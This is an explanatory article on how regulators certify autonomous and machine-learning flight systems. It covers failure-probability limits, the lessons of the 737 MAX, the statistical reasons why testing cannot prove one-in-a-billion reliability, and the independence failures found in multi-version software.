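# Certifying AI pilots and autonomous flight systems when failures must be extremely rare

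## Autonomous flight systems and how they are approved

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that an aircraft or system meets the safety rules. Regulators have certified autopilots and automatic landing systems for decades. Developers now want approval for systems that do more of the pilot's work, some of which use neural networks. Such a system could fly every test perfectly and still not be proven safe enough, because the worst failures must be limited to about one in a billion flight hours. Even if they happened a thousand times more often than that, a test programme of any practical length would probably not include one.

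Joby Aviation, an American company, recently sent a modified Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine utility aircraft, 5,150 kilometres from California to North Carolina. According to CzechCrunch's *Autonomní letectví zažívá boom* ("Autonomous aviation is booming", 2026), the aircraft taxied, took off and landed by itself while operators monitored it from the ground, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls. The flight provides very little evidence about rare failures, because an aircraft that crashed on one such crossing in a thousand would still have had a 99.9 per cent chance of completing it safely.

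Regulators therefore require assurance as well as flight tests. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety, and much of that evidence concerns how engineers specified, wrote and checked the system on the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) credits aviation's safety record partly to this kind of systems engineering, alongside testing, clear responsibility and the management of risks in service. A neural network weakens this part of the case because its behaviour is learned from training data rather than written by engineers. The regulator then has an incomplete development record as well as too few flights to show that failures are rare enough.

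### Four kinds of system

People call at least four kinds of equipment "autonomous", and most of that equipment contains no machine learning at all.

An ordinary autopilot holds a heading, altitude or route that the pilot has chosen. It measures how far the aircraft is from that target and moves the control surfaces to correct the difference, using formulas that engineers worked out in advance. The pilot still has to deal with a blocked runway or a changed instruction from air traffic control.

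Automatic landing with ground radio guidance uses the same method down to the runway, again following written rules. Transmitters beside the runway send two radio beams, one marking the centreline and the other the descent path. Receivers on the aircraft measure the deviation from each beam, a radio altimeter measures the height above the ground, and near the surface the software raises the nose and reduces thrust for touchdown. Airliners can land this way in very poor visibility, but only if the runway has the equipment, the wind is within limits, and the crew has set up the system and is monitoring it.

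Emergency autoland lands an aircraft when the pilot cannot. It activates when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot has stopped responding, then picks an airport, flies there, lands and brings the aircraft to a stop. Garmin's Autoland, for light aircraft, is the best-known example. Emergency autoland replaces the pilot more completely than any other system in service, without using machine learning. Programmers can write rules for ranking nearby runways by length, distance and weather, and satellite navigation provides the aircraft's position.

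The newer "AI pilots" are a looser category. A reporter for CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026) rode in a Caravan fitted with a system from the company Merlin. The system answered a mock air traffic controller by radio in a synthetic voice, turned after the test pilot said "Authorize", and landed in a slight crosswind. In a release on its certification work, Merlin (2026) applies the term "machine learning" only to natural language processing, the part that handles speech. The release lists the flight control computer as a separate component and does not describe it as learned, so it gives no basis for assuming that a neural network moves the controls.

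Other developers want a learned component (a part of the system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules) to be more directly involved in landing. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes a worked case on a visual landing guidance system, which the agency studied with the company Daedalean. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems and aviation safety at Stanford University, told CNN that designers intend the newer systems to handle a broader range of unexpected situations than rule-based automation can.

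Product names are a poor guide to how much a system automates or whether machine learning helped shape it. Reliable Robotics, another American developer, plans a first product that starts the engines, taxies, takes off and lands, and CzechCrunch likens it to an advanced autopilot. According to the FAA, machine learning has already shaped the latest collision avoidance standards, ACAS X, in which risk models developed with machine learning replaced the older system's hand-designed scenarios. The FAA also objects to describing AI in human terms, saying that it "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions". The distinction matters in practice because a copilot can bear responsibility for a mistake, whereas responsibility for a piece of equipment stays with whoever designed or maintains it.

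### How a neural network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A network that finds runways in camera images takes in the brightness of each pixel as a number. It multiplies these numbers by adjustable values called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function. It repeats this process layer after layer until it produces a few numbers that represent the runway's position in the image.

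The network's weights start out random, so its first answers are useless. It is trained on a large set of images in which people have marked the runway. For each image, a formula called the cost function measures the gap between the network's answer and the marked one. The training algorithm then calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would widen or narrow the gap, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that narrows it. After many repetitions the answers become good, including, if training has gone well, on images that were not in the training set. EASA calls this supervised learning, and its 2024 paper covers it in more detail than other types of training.

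A neural network can learn to recognize a runway without anyone writing rules for what a runway looks like. This is the method's advantage, since no one has managed to write such rules for every light, season and surface, but it also makes the network difficult to certify. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (2026), developers of conventional software must connect each function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software satisfies it. A neural network has no comparable parts to connect to requirements. An engineer can see that a certain weight is 0.37 and still not know whether the network will mistake a wet taxiway for the runway. The FAA describes such an implementation as "learned, rather than designed", and accepts that its weights cannot be traced back to higher-level requirements.

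The FAA separates *learned* AI, whose weights stay fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps adjusting in service. Fixed weights make certification somewhat easier because the regulator examines the same system that will later fly. A retrained version must go through safety assurance again before installation. The FAA treats systems that keep learning in flight as a research topic.

### What the regulators approve

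A new autonomous flight system needs more than one kind of approval. The FAA oversees the design, production and airworthiness of civil aircraft in the United States. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) identifies the two main sets of rules as Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, which governs the certification of a design, and Part 25, which contains the airworthiness standards for transport-category aircraft, including airliners. Four approvals matter for autonomous flight systems.

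- **The design.** A type certificate covers a model of aircraft, including its equipment and limits. Adding a learned component later reopens the question: an aircraft that already holds a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again to incorporate AI, according to the FAA.
- **Each aircraft.** Every aircraft built to the design needs its own certificate that it conforms to the design and is fit to fly.
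- **The operation.** The airline needs permission for the way it means to use the aircraft, which takes in maintenance, dispatch and the weather in which it may land.
- **The crew.** Pilots need licences, and training on the equipment in front of them.

In Europe EASA approves the design, while national authorities issue most of the other certificates under common European rules.

AVweb's *Merlin Plans Autonomy System For Large Cargo Aircraft* (2026) notes that most airline cargo operations assume two pilots, so a freighter with a certified autonomous system would still need further regulatory review before it could fly with fewer. Regulators approve companies as well as products. *Merlin Gains New Zealand Design Authority* (Ryan, 2026) describes one such company approval, which lets the developer sign off certain aircraft design changes internally. A company can hold that authority before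 any regulator has certified its autonomous system.

The rules for aircraft equipment mostly specify results rather than methods. The system must perform its intended function, and the designer must reduce the effects of any failure to an acceptable level. Some rules, though, assume a human pilot, such as the take-off performance standards, which are based on a pilot raising the nose at a set speed. Brazil's Embraer has built software that does this on its E195-E2 airliner, and the country's regulator had to write a special condition, an extra requirement for a novel feature, to establish how far the software may deviate from the set speed. UA.News' *Brazil certifies automatic takeoff system for Embraer E195-E2 aircraft* (2026) reports that Brazil has certified the system but the FAA has not. The FAA's draft condition would allow the deviation to lengthen the take-off by no more than 1 per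 cent with both engines running, and not at all after an engine failure. The process has taken nearly five years since Embraer applied to change the type certificate in December 2021, even though the system automates one well-defined manoeuvre and the pilots still steer along the centreline.

For the method, companies turn to industry standards that the regulators accept. Three come up constantly:

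- **ARP4754B** governs the development of the aircraft and its systems, from the first requirements to the check that the finished system meets them.
- **ARP4761A** governs the safety assessment, in which engineers work out what could fail, how serious the result would be and how likely it is.
- **DO-178C** governs the software, and sets out the evidence that the code does what its requirements call for.

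(The FAA's roadmap cites the previous editions of the first two, ARP4754A and ARP4761.) Under these standards, engineers derive system requirements from aircraft requirements, and software requirements from system requirements, checking each set against the one above it. This process fails near the lowest level when a component is learned. The FAA expects the higher-level guidance to work for AI largely unchanged, but it concedes that the existing guidance for software and complex hardware "is not adequate to address learned AI implementations".

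### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI applications by how much authority the human user keeps. Its 2024 concept paper defines three main levels and splits each in two.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Subdivision |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance to human | The system informs or advises. The person makes every decision and carries out every action. | 1A: adds to what the person can perceive or analyse. 1B: helps the person choose a decision or action. |
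| 2: human-AI teaming | The system can select and carry out actions. The person oversees it throughout and can override it at any time. | 2A: cooperation. 2B: collaboration. |
| 3: advanced automation | The system has full authority to decide and act. | 3A: a person monitors from a distance. 3B: no person takes part. |

A system that suggests the next radio frequency to the pilot would be Level 1. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, adds a Level 0 for automated gathering and analysis of information with no link to any decision. The 2024 paper covers only Levels 1 and 2. The proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, is the first to cover Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. None of these papers is law, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More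 AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the agency had not yet replied to public comments on its first formal proposal.

The levels measure how much authority a system has, not how dangerous its failure would be. A Level 1 display that misleads a pilot close to the ground could do more harm than a Level 3 system that adjusts the cabin temperature. Engineers grade the danger separately in the safety assessment, which determines how strict the development process has to be. The levels also don't show whether a system uses machine learning. Emergency autoland is autonomous in the everyday sense and has roughly the authority of Level 3, but it has no learned components.

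### An invented cargo fleet

The later calculations use the example of an invented airline with invented figures. It has 100 cargo aircraft, each making 1,000 two-hour flights a year, so the fleet makes 100,000 landings and flies 200,000 hours a year. As an aircraft approaches the runway, a neural network finds the runway's position in images from a forward-facing camera. Conventional software uses that position to steer the aircraft down to the runway. The developer trained the network before delivery, and its weights do not change in service.

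Under EASA's definitions, this would be a Level 2 system if a pilot on board watched the landing and could take over at any moment. The same camera and network would be a Level 3A system if the airline moved the pilot to a control room on the ground and gave the system full authority to land.

If the network badly misplaces the runway once in 100,000 landings, a pilot who makes 300 landings a year for thirty years, or 9,000 in total, would most likely never see it happen. Across a fleet that makes about 100,000 landings a year, it would happen about once a year.

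## Setting the failure rate the system must meet

The permitted failure rate depends on the effect of the failure, and engineers settle this early in the design, in the safety assessment. A landing error that happens once a year across the cargo fleet may be tolerable if the pilot only has to go around (abandon the approach and climb away), but it is far too frequent if it destroys the aircraft. For large aircraft, the usual method is in the FAA's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how to comply with section 25.1309, the general rule for aircraft equipment and systems.

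### From functions to limits

The assessment starts with a list of functions, the jobs that the aircraft and its systems have to do. One function in the cargo fleet is to supply the runway's position during the approach. Engineers then ask how each function can fail. It may stop or give wrong results, with or without warning the crew. The first version of this list covers the whole aircraft and ignores how the designer plans to build each function, so a neural network and a radio receiver that do the same job start with the same failures to consider.

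Next, the engineers grade each failure by its effect. If the camera system stops working at 300 metres and warns the pilot, the pilot goes around, which adds a little work. If the system reports a position 40 metres to one side of the runway without warning, and the aircraft follows it to the ground, the result is catastrophic. Removing the people on board would not automatically lower that grade, because the FAA normally treats any failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic.

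The grade determines how often the failure may happen:

| Severity | Typical effect | Official term for the permitted frequency | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
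| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

EASA's equivalent guidance, AMC 25.1309, uses the same classes and probability terms, which the two agencies have harmonized. The training company Sassofia (2024) summarizes the European definition of "extremely improbable" as a failure that nobody expects during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. The FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic failures, because data on component failures are rarely precise. It does not require a calculation for minor failures.

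To check a design against its limit, engineers usually draw a fault tree, a diagram that works down from the failure to the combinations of component faults that could cause it. Suppose a main component fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and the chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed is 1 in 10,000. If the two faults are independent, both components will be out of action about once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer can estimate the first two figures from tests and service records, but the third comes from multiplying them, not from measurement.

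The multiplication is valid only if the faults are independent. It doesn't hold for a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. The FAA therefore also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, have a catastrophic result. Faults that the developer cannot show to be independent count as a single failure. If the cargo aircraft relied on one camera and one network with nothing to catch their errors, it would break this rule no matter how reliable both were.

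Developers can also factor in how rare some outside conditions are when they calculate the probability of a failure. The FAA accepts a probability of 1 in 100 flights for a crosswind above 20 knots during take-off or landing, and also lists a newer estimate of 3 in 1,000. Developers normally can't do this for conditions the aircraft is designed to handle. If the cargo aircraft is meant to land in fog, they have to assume fog on every landing.

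### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure from assumptions they made in the 1960s while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA gives the steps in its history of the method:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Aircraft systems caused roughly 10 per cent of them, so the limit for all systems together became one in 10 million hours.
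3. Adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions.
4. They gave each condition an equal share of the limit.

In figures, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The first step rounds the accident record, and the second is a rough estimate. The number 100 and the equal shares are conventions. The older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, calls the assumption of about 100 conditions arbitrary. If regulators had assumed 1,000 conditions, the limit would now be one in 10 billion. The calculation also reflects a policy choice that systems on a new aircraft should cause no more accidents than systems had caused before.

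Under the division into equal shares, a type of airliner can be expected to have several catastrophes even though each failure condition is unlikely ever to cause one. If the type has 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours over its life, the fleet flies 60 million hours. A catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 6 per cent chance of occurring in that time, which fits the official description of something nobody expects to see. If the type had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be six.

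The FAA says that the figures are not targets for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and that record justifies the limit better than the original derivation does. But the record comes from conventional systems, so it is weaker support for applying the same method to a neural network. A design with a calculated failure rate below one in a billion still does not comply if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

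### Smaller aircraft and drones

The same reasoning gives looser limits for small aircraft because their accident record is worse. The FAA's 2011 circular for them, AC 23.1309-1E, starts from about one fatal accident in 10,000 hours for simple single-engine aircraft flying in poor visibility. It attributes 10 per cent to systems and assumes ten catastrophic failure conditions instead of 100, which gives a limit of one in a million hours. The circular sorts small aircraft into four classes:

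| Class | Typical aircraft | Limit for a catastrophic failure, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds (2,700 kg) | 1 in a million |
| II | Several piston engines or a turbine engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 1 in 10 million |
| III | Heavier than 6,000 pounds | 1 in 100 million |
| IV | Commuter aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The Cessna Caravan, which Joby and Merlin have used for their trials, would fall into the third class. A landing system certified for a Caravan could therefore fail ten times as often as the airliner limit allows. A good record on the Caravan would not be enough to show that the system meets the airliner limit.

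Most small drones need no airworthiness certificate. For riskier flights, European regulators use a method called the specific operations risk assessment, which aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. The permitted failure rate then depends on how likely a crash is to kill someone. If only one crash in 10,000 would kill somebody, as might be true over empty farmland, the operator could lose control of the drone once in 100 hours and still meet the target. The same drone over a crowded street would need to be far more reliable. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the stricter limit of one in a billion to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas.

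### Why software has levels instead of failure rates

The numerical limits have so far applied only to hardware. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the standards for aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Instead, they set grades called development assurance levels, which require stricter development when a failure would be more severe.

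DO-178C, the software standard, has five of them:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each possible outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
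| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

Suppose a program reduces thrust if the landing gear is down *and* the aircraft is below 15 metres. At Level A, the tests would have to show that the gear position and the height can each change the result on their own.

Regulators treat software differently from mechanical parts because it fails differently. Pumps wear out, and engineers can estimate how often from the records of thousands of them. Software fails because of programming mistakes, which are present in every copy from the day of delivery and have an effect only when a particular combination of inputs occurs. Two computers running the same program will make the same mistake together, so it would be meaningless to multiply their failure rates, as one might for two pumps.

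Testing every possible case would solve the problem, and engineers can come close to that for a simple device. The FAA accepts that it is impossible or impractical for complex systems, which have too many internal states and too many ways to interact. Engineers use development assurance instead. They check every requirement, and check the code against those requirements, which should find most of the mistakes. However, nobody can convert the result into a failure rate. Regulators require Level A where a failure could be catastrophic, but meeting all 71 objectives does not show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

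It is possible to define a failure rate for software, and Pai does so for a trained network. A network with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same image, so each possible image is either one it gets right or one it gets wrong. Its probability of failure is the combined probability of meeting the images it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ 1(*x*) × P(*x*)

Here *x* is an image, P(*x*) is the probability of encountering it in service, and 1(*x*) equals 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cargo fleet's network fails only when a low sun shines on a wet runway. If that happens on 1 approach in 1,000, and the network misplaces the runway on 1 in 100 of those approaches, its failure rate is 1 in 100,000 landings. Moving the aircraft to a rainier coast could double that rate, even with the same network.

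The definition is less useful for ordinary software, because an engineer who knows which inputs cause a mistake will usually correct the code. A neural network normally keeps some errors after training, and its developer can't remove one by rewriting a line of code. A numerical limit on the remaining errors therefore makes sense, and Pai expects regulators to require such a limit for learned components in addition to a development assurance level.

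His worked example is a system that uses a neural network to find no-entry signs in camera images and warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about them. The pilots are already looking for the signs, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, which may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. After allowing for other causes and for the two signs an aircraft meets on an average flight, the learned component may fail on 2 flights in 10,000. That is a realistic target for a neural network, but the failure is only minor.

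### The limit for the cargo fleet

An undetected position error is catastrophic for the cargo fleet, whose flights each last two hours. A limit of one such error in a billion flight hours would allow two per billion flights. Each flight has one landing, so if landing errors accounted for the whole allowance, the limit would also be two per billion landings.

The FAA's guidance is stricter, requiring a failure that matters only during one phase of flight to meet the limit for that phase. The developer may not spread the risk over the hours of cruise. Instead, the developer calculates the probability per flight as if the flight lasted one hour, which lowers the limit to one in a billion per landing. Without this rule, an aircraft on ten-hour flights could have ten times as many failures per landing as an aircraft on one-hour flights.

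At 100,000 landings a year, the fleet would reach a billion landings after 10,000 years. A network that badly misplaces the runway once in 100,000 landings exceeds the limit by a factor of 10,000. It could still be part of an acceptable design, but only if an independent safeguard caught all but one in 10,000 of these errors. The safeguard would have to do slightly better than that, because the limit applies to the failure condition as a whole, and a damaged camera or a faulty computer could also send the aircraft to the wrong place.

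### The Boeing 737 MAX

The limit will be wrong if the severity grade behind it is wrong, and that grade often depends on what the pilots are expected to do. The Boeing 737 MAX is a clear case of that expectation being wrong. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

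Boeing graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. It assumed pilots would notice the nose dropping, react within about four seconds, and correct it with the controls. If the movement continued, they would follow an existing procedure to cut power to the motor that moves the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

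On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. False warnings about airspeed, altitude and an approaching stall distracted the crew. The pilots countered its nose-down movements more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a similar sequence killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the FAA lifted its order in November 2020. Boeing's revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors and activates only once for each high-nose event.

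The problem in the MCAS accidents was the severity grade. The rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure but not a catastrophic one, so a catastrophic grade would have ruled out relying on one sensor, however reliable it was. A better estimate of the sensor's failure rate would not have prevented the accidents. Stricter programming would not have helped much either, because MCAS did what its requirements called for.

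The US Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Under the FAA's 2024 circular, which carries out one of the Act's instructions, developers should document failure modes and the pilot response times they assume. They should also check that pilots will recognize a warning and have time to act, and consider the effect of a late response or none at all. Some of the circular's content predates the accidents, since an industry working group had recommended changes to the rule and its guidance in 2010.

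As in the old approach, the FAA considers it unfeasible to put a probability on pilot error. If specialists judge that the crew can recognize a warning and respond without being overloaded, the developer may assume that the crew responds correctly. For the cargo fleet, a judgement that a pilot can notice a misplaced runway in the last seconds of an approach could move the error from catastrophic to a lower grade and raise the permitted failure rate a hundredfold or more.

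### Today's accident rates

Airline flying is now much safer than it was when British regulators chose the limit. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, put the rate of fatal accidents at roughly 10 to 100 times one in a billion. That rate covers every cause, including weather and pilot error, while the limit applies to one failure condition, so the two are not directly comparable.

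Comparing the accident rate with the original assumptions is fairer. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. If the average flight lasted two and a half hours, that is about one fatal accident in 14 million flight hours, whereas the British regulators assumed one severe accident in a million. One year's count is too small to give a precise rate, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. If we repeat their calculation with the newer figure and keep the 10 per cent and the 100 conditions, the limit becomes about 7 in 100 billion flight hours.

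The original limit for all aircraft systems together was one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours, which would allow about ten a year at today's traffic. There were seven fatal accidents from all causes in 2024, so existing systems must be performing better than the limits require. A new landing system that only just met its limit of one failure in a billion landings would still add little to the total. If every airliner in the world used it, it would cause about one accident every 25 years.

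## Calculating how much testing would prove that rate

A test without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each landing, and the outcome of one landing does not affect the next. Its chance of completing *n* landings without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. By convention, engineers rule out any value of *p* that would give such a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance:

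e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper confidence limit. The same formula works when *n* is a number of flight hours, and for 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates how much testing each confidence level requires.

Showing a rate below one in a billion flight hours therefore takes 3 billion hours without a failure. The world's airlines fly about 100 million hours a year at 2024 traffic levels, so every airliner would have to fly with the new system for 30 years.

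The invented cargo fleet flies 200,000 hours a year, so it would need 15,000 years and 1.5 billion landings to prove that rate. The FAA's stricter rule for failures that matter only during landing sets the limit at one in a billion per landing, which doubles the requirement to 3 billion landings and 30,000 years. One year without a failure, with 100,000 landings, would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000 per landing, which is 30,000 times the limit.

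A system that only just met the limit would probably fail this test, because it would average three failures in 3 billion landings. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing the test with no failures, a system would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit. If the test allowed one failure, it would have to cover 4.7 billion landings to support the same claim.

### Butler and Finelli's calculation

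The best-known version of this argument is in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli. They calculated how long engineers would wait, on average, to see a single failure. They assumed a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour.

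| Copies of the system on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. Even the times in the table are too short for a sound estimate, because a single failure gives only a rough idea of the rate.

Developers can try to shorten testing with a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extends the curve to predict the rate of the corrected program. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent over six stages of debugging, and the fitted curve implied that each further correction would cut the rate by a factor of about four. To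 meet their requirement, a flight control program that handles ten inputs a second can fail on at most about 3 inputs in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). According to the curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The wait is so long because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites records from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years. He also describes a command and control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

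Faster testing helps only if the system receives few inputs in normal use. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's requirement would take 16 days for a system that handles one input a month, and 32 years for one that handles one an hour. At ten inputs a second, which they give as a typical minimum for digital flight control, it would again take 1.14 million years. Even the shorter times are optimistic, because systems with infrequent inputs usually do more computing for each one, and the tester must also check each answer.

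The time needed to collect images limits how quickly a developer can test a neural network that reads them. At 1,000 images a second, one computer could process 3 billion images in five weeks. But these images would have to come from 3 billion separate landings, since successive frames of one approach show the same runway in the same light. The cargo fleet would take 30,000 years to record them. Artificial images would remove the wait, but the developer would then have to show that they represent real approaches well enough. The same problem affects simulation methods that concentrate on rare failures to save computing time.

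### What a clean record implies about the future

The 3/*n* limit describes how often an unsafe system would pass the test. A regulator would rather know the probability that the system is safe, which the limit does not give. The regulator can calculate this with Bayesian statistics after stating a prior, meaning how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two software reliability researchers, worked out a simple case in 1993. They began with no preference between failure rates, so that every rate was equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the high rates have become less plausible, and the chance of a further *s* hours without one is

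*t* / (*t* + *s*)

If *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half, so, as Littlewood puts it, a system that has run for a certain time without failing has a 50:50 chance of doing so for the same time again. After one clean year, the cargo fleet would have an even chance of a second and a 1 in 11 chance of ten more. To be 95 per cent sure of thirty more clean years, the airline would first need 570 clean years.

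These odds are poor partly because the prior is so pessimistic. It treats all failure rates as equally plausible, which gives very little weight to rates near one in a billion, although a regulator who has seen the design and development records may have good reason to expect such a rate. A more favourable prior would improve the odds, but when a test produces no failures, the result depends so heavily on the prior that a developer could get almost any answer by choosing a suitable prior.

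### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use prior knowledge without having to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the rate is below this figure". The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

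Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. The assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a demanding engineering goal, ε, and wants to show that it is below a looser limit, *p*. The worst case puts the rate exactly at the goal with probability θ, and otherwise just above the limit, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. After *n* miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the car meets the limit is at least approximately

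θe^(−ε*n*) / [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)]

In their example, the limit is the death rate for human drivers in the United States, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower. The ordinary 3/*n* calculation requires 275 million miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the limit. The conservative method requires 69 million miles if prior confidence that the system meets the goal is 90 per cent, and 476 million if it is 10 per cent.

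Suppose the cargo fleet's developer is already 90 per cent confident that the system fails no more than once in 100 billion landings, a hundred times better than the limit. By the same formula, reaching 95 per cent confidence in the limit itself would take the fleet about 755 million landings without a failure, or some 7,500 years. A developer who started with 95 per cent confidence would need no landings. Flight testing therefore contributes almost nothing at this level, and the safety case depends on how the developer justifies that initial confidence.

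Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for it, including simulation and the verification of simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. They would set the starting figure by looking at similar past systems that passed similar checks and finding what fraction turned out to have no safety faults after long use. Learned landing systems have little history of this kind. Even for conventional software, Littlewood considers the quality of development weak evidence, because few data link development methods to reliability in service, and the same method produces different results from project to project.

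A failure during testing also sharply increases the mileage the conservative method requires. If one death occurs, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it would take 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles, even with 90 per cent prior confidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally plausible requires 1.15 billion miles.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much an unjustified prior can reduce the testing required. Their assessor wants to be 99 per cent sure that a program will respond correctly the next 46 times it has to act. If the assessor's prior treats all failure rates as equally plausible, 4,602 successes are enough. If the assessor specifies only how much probability that prior gives to each of three ranges of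 failure rates, the number rises to 46,861. The difference comes from the extra detail in the full prior, for which an assessor rarely has evidence. Salako and Muhammad accept that demonstrating extremely low failure rates will often remain infeasible. For automated driving, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) likewise concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less testing on real roads.

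### Using several programs instead of one

Redundancy could reduce the testing needed if programs fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate programs for the same task, and the aircraft follows the majority. The system then fails only if at least two programs are wrong on the same input. If each program fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, the system fails on about 3 inputs in a trillion. Engineers could measure each program's failure rate and use it to calculate the system's rate.

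We can learn very little from the calculation unless the programs fail independently. For a system that runs once a second, Butler and Finelli get a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour with independence, but without it the probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

In 1986 the American computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, without cooperating. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs, and Butler and Finelli give the average failure rate as 0.0007 per input. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on no more than about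 170 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

Algirdas Avizienis had developed this use of multiple programs at the University of California, Los Angeles. He and his colleagues disputed the result, arguing that the task was small and that the students had not followed the method's stricter rules for development and testing. Better procedures might have prevented many of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson published a reply in 1990, and other researchers also found in their experiments that versions failed together too often.

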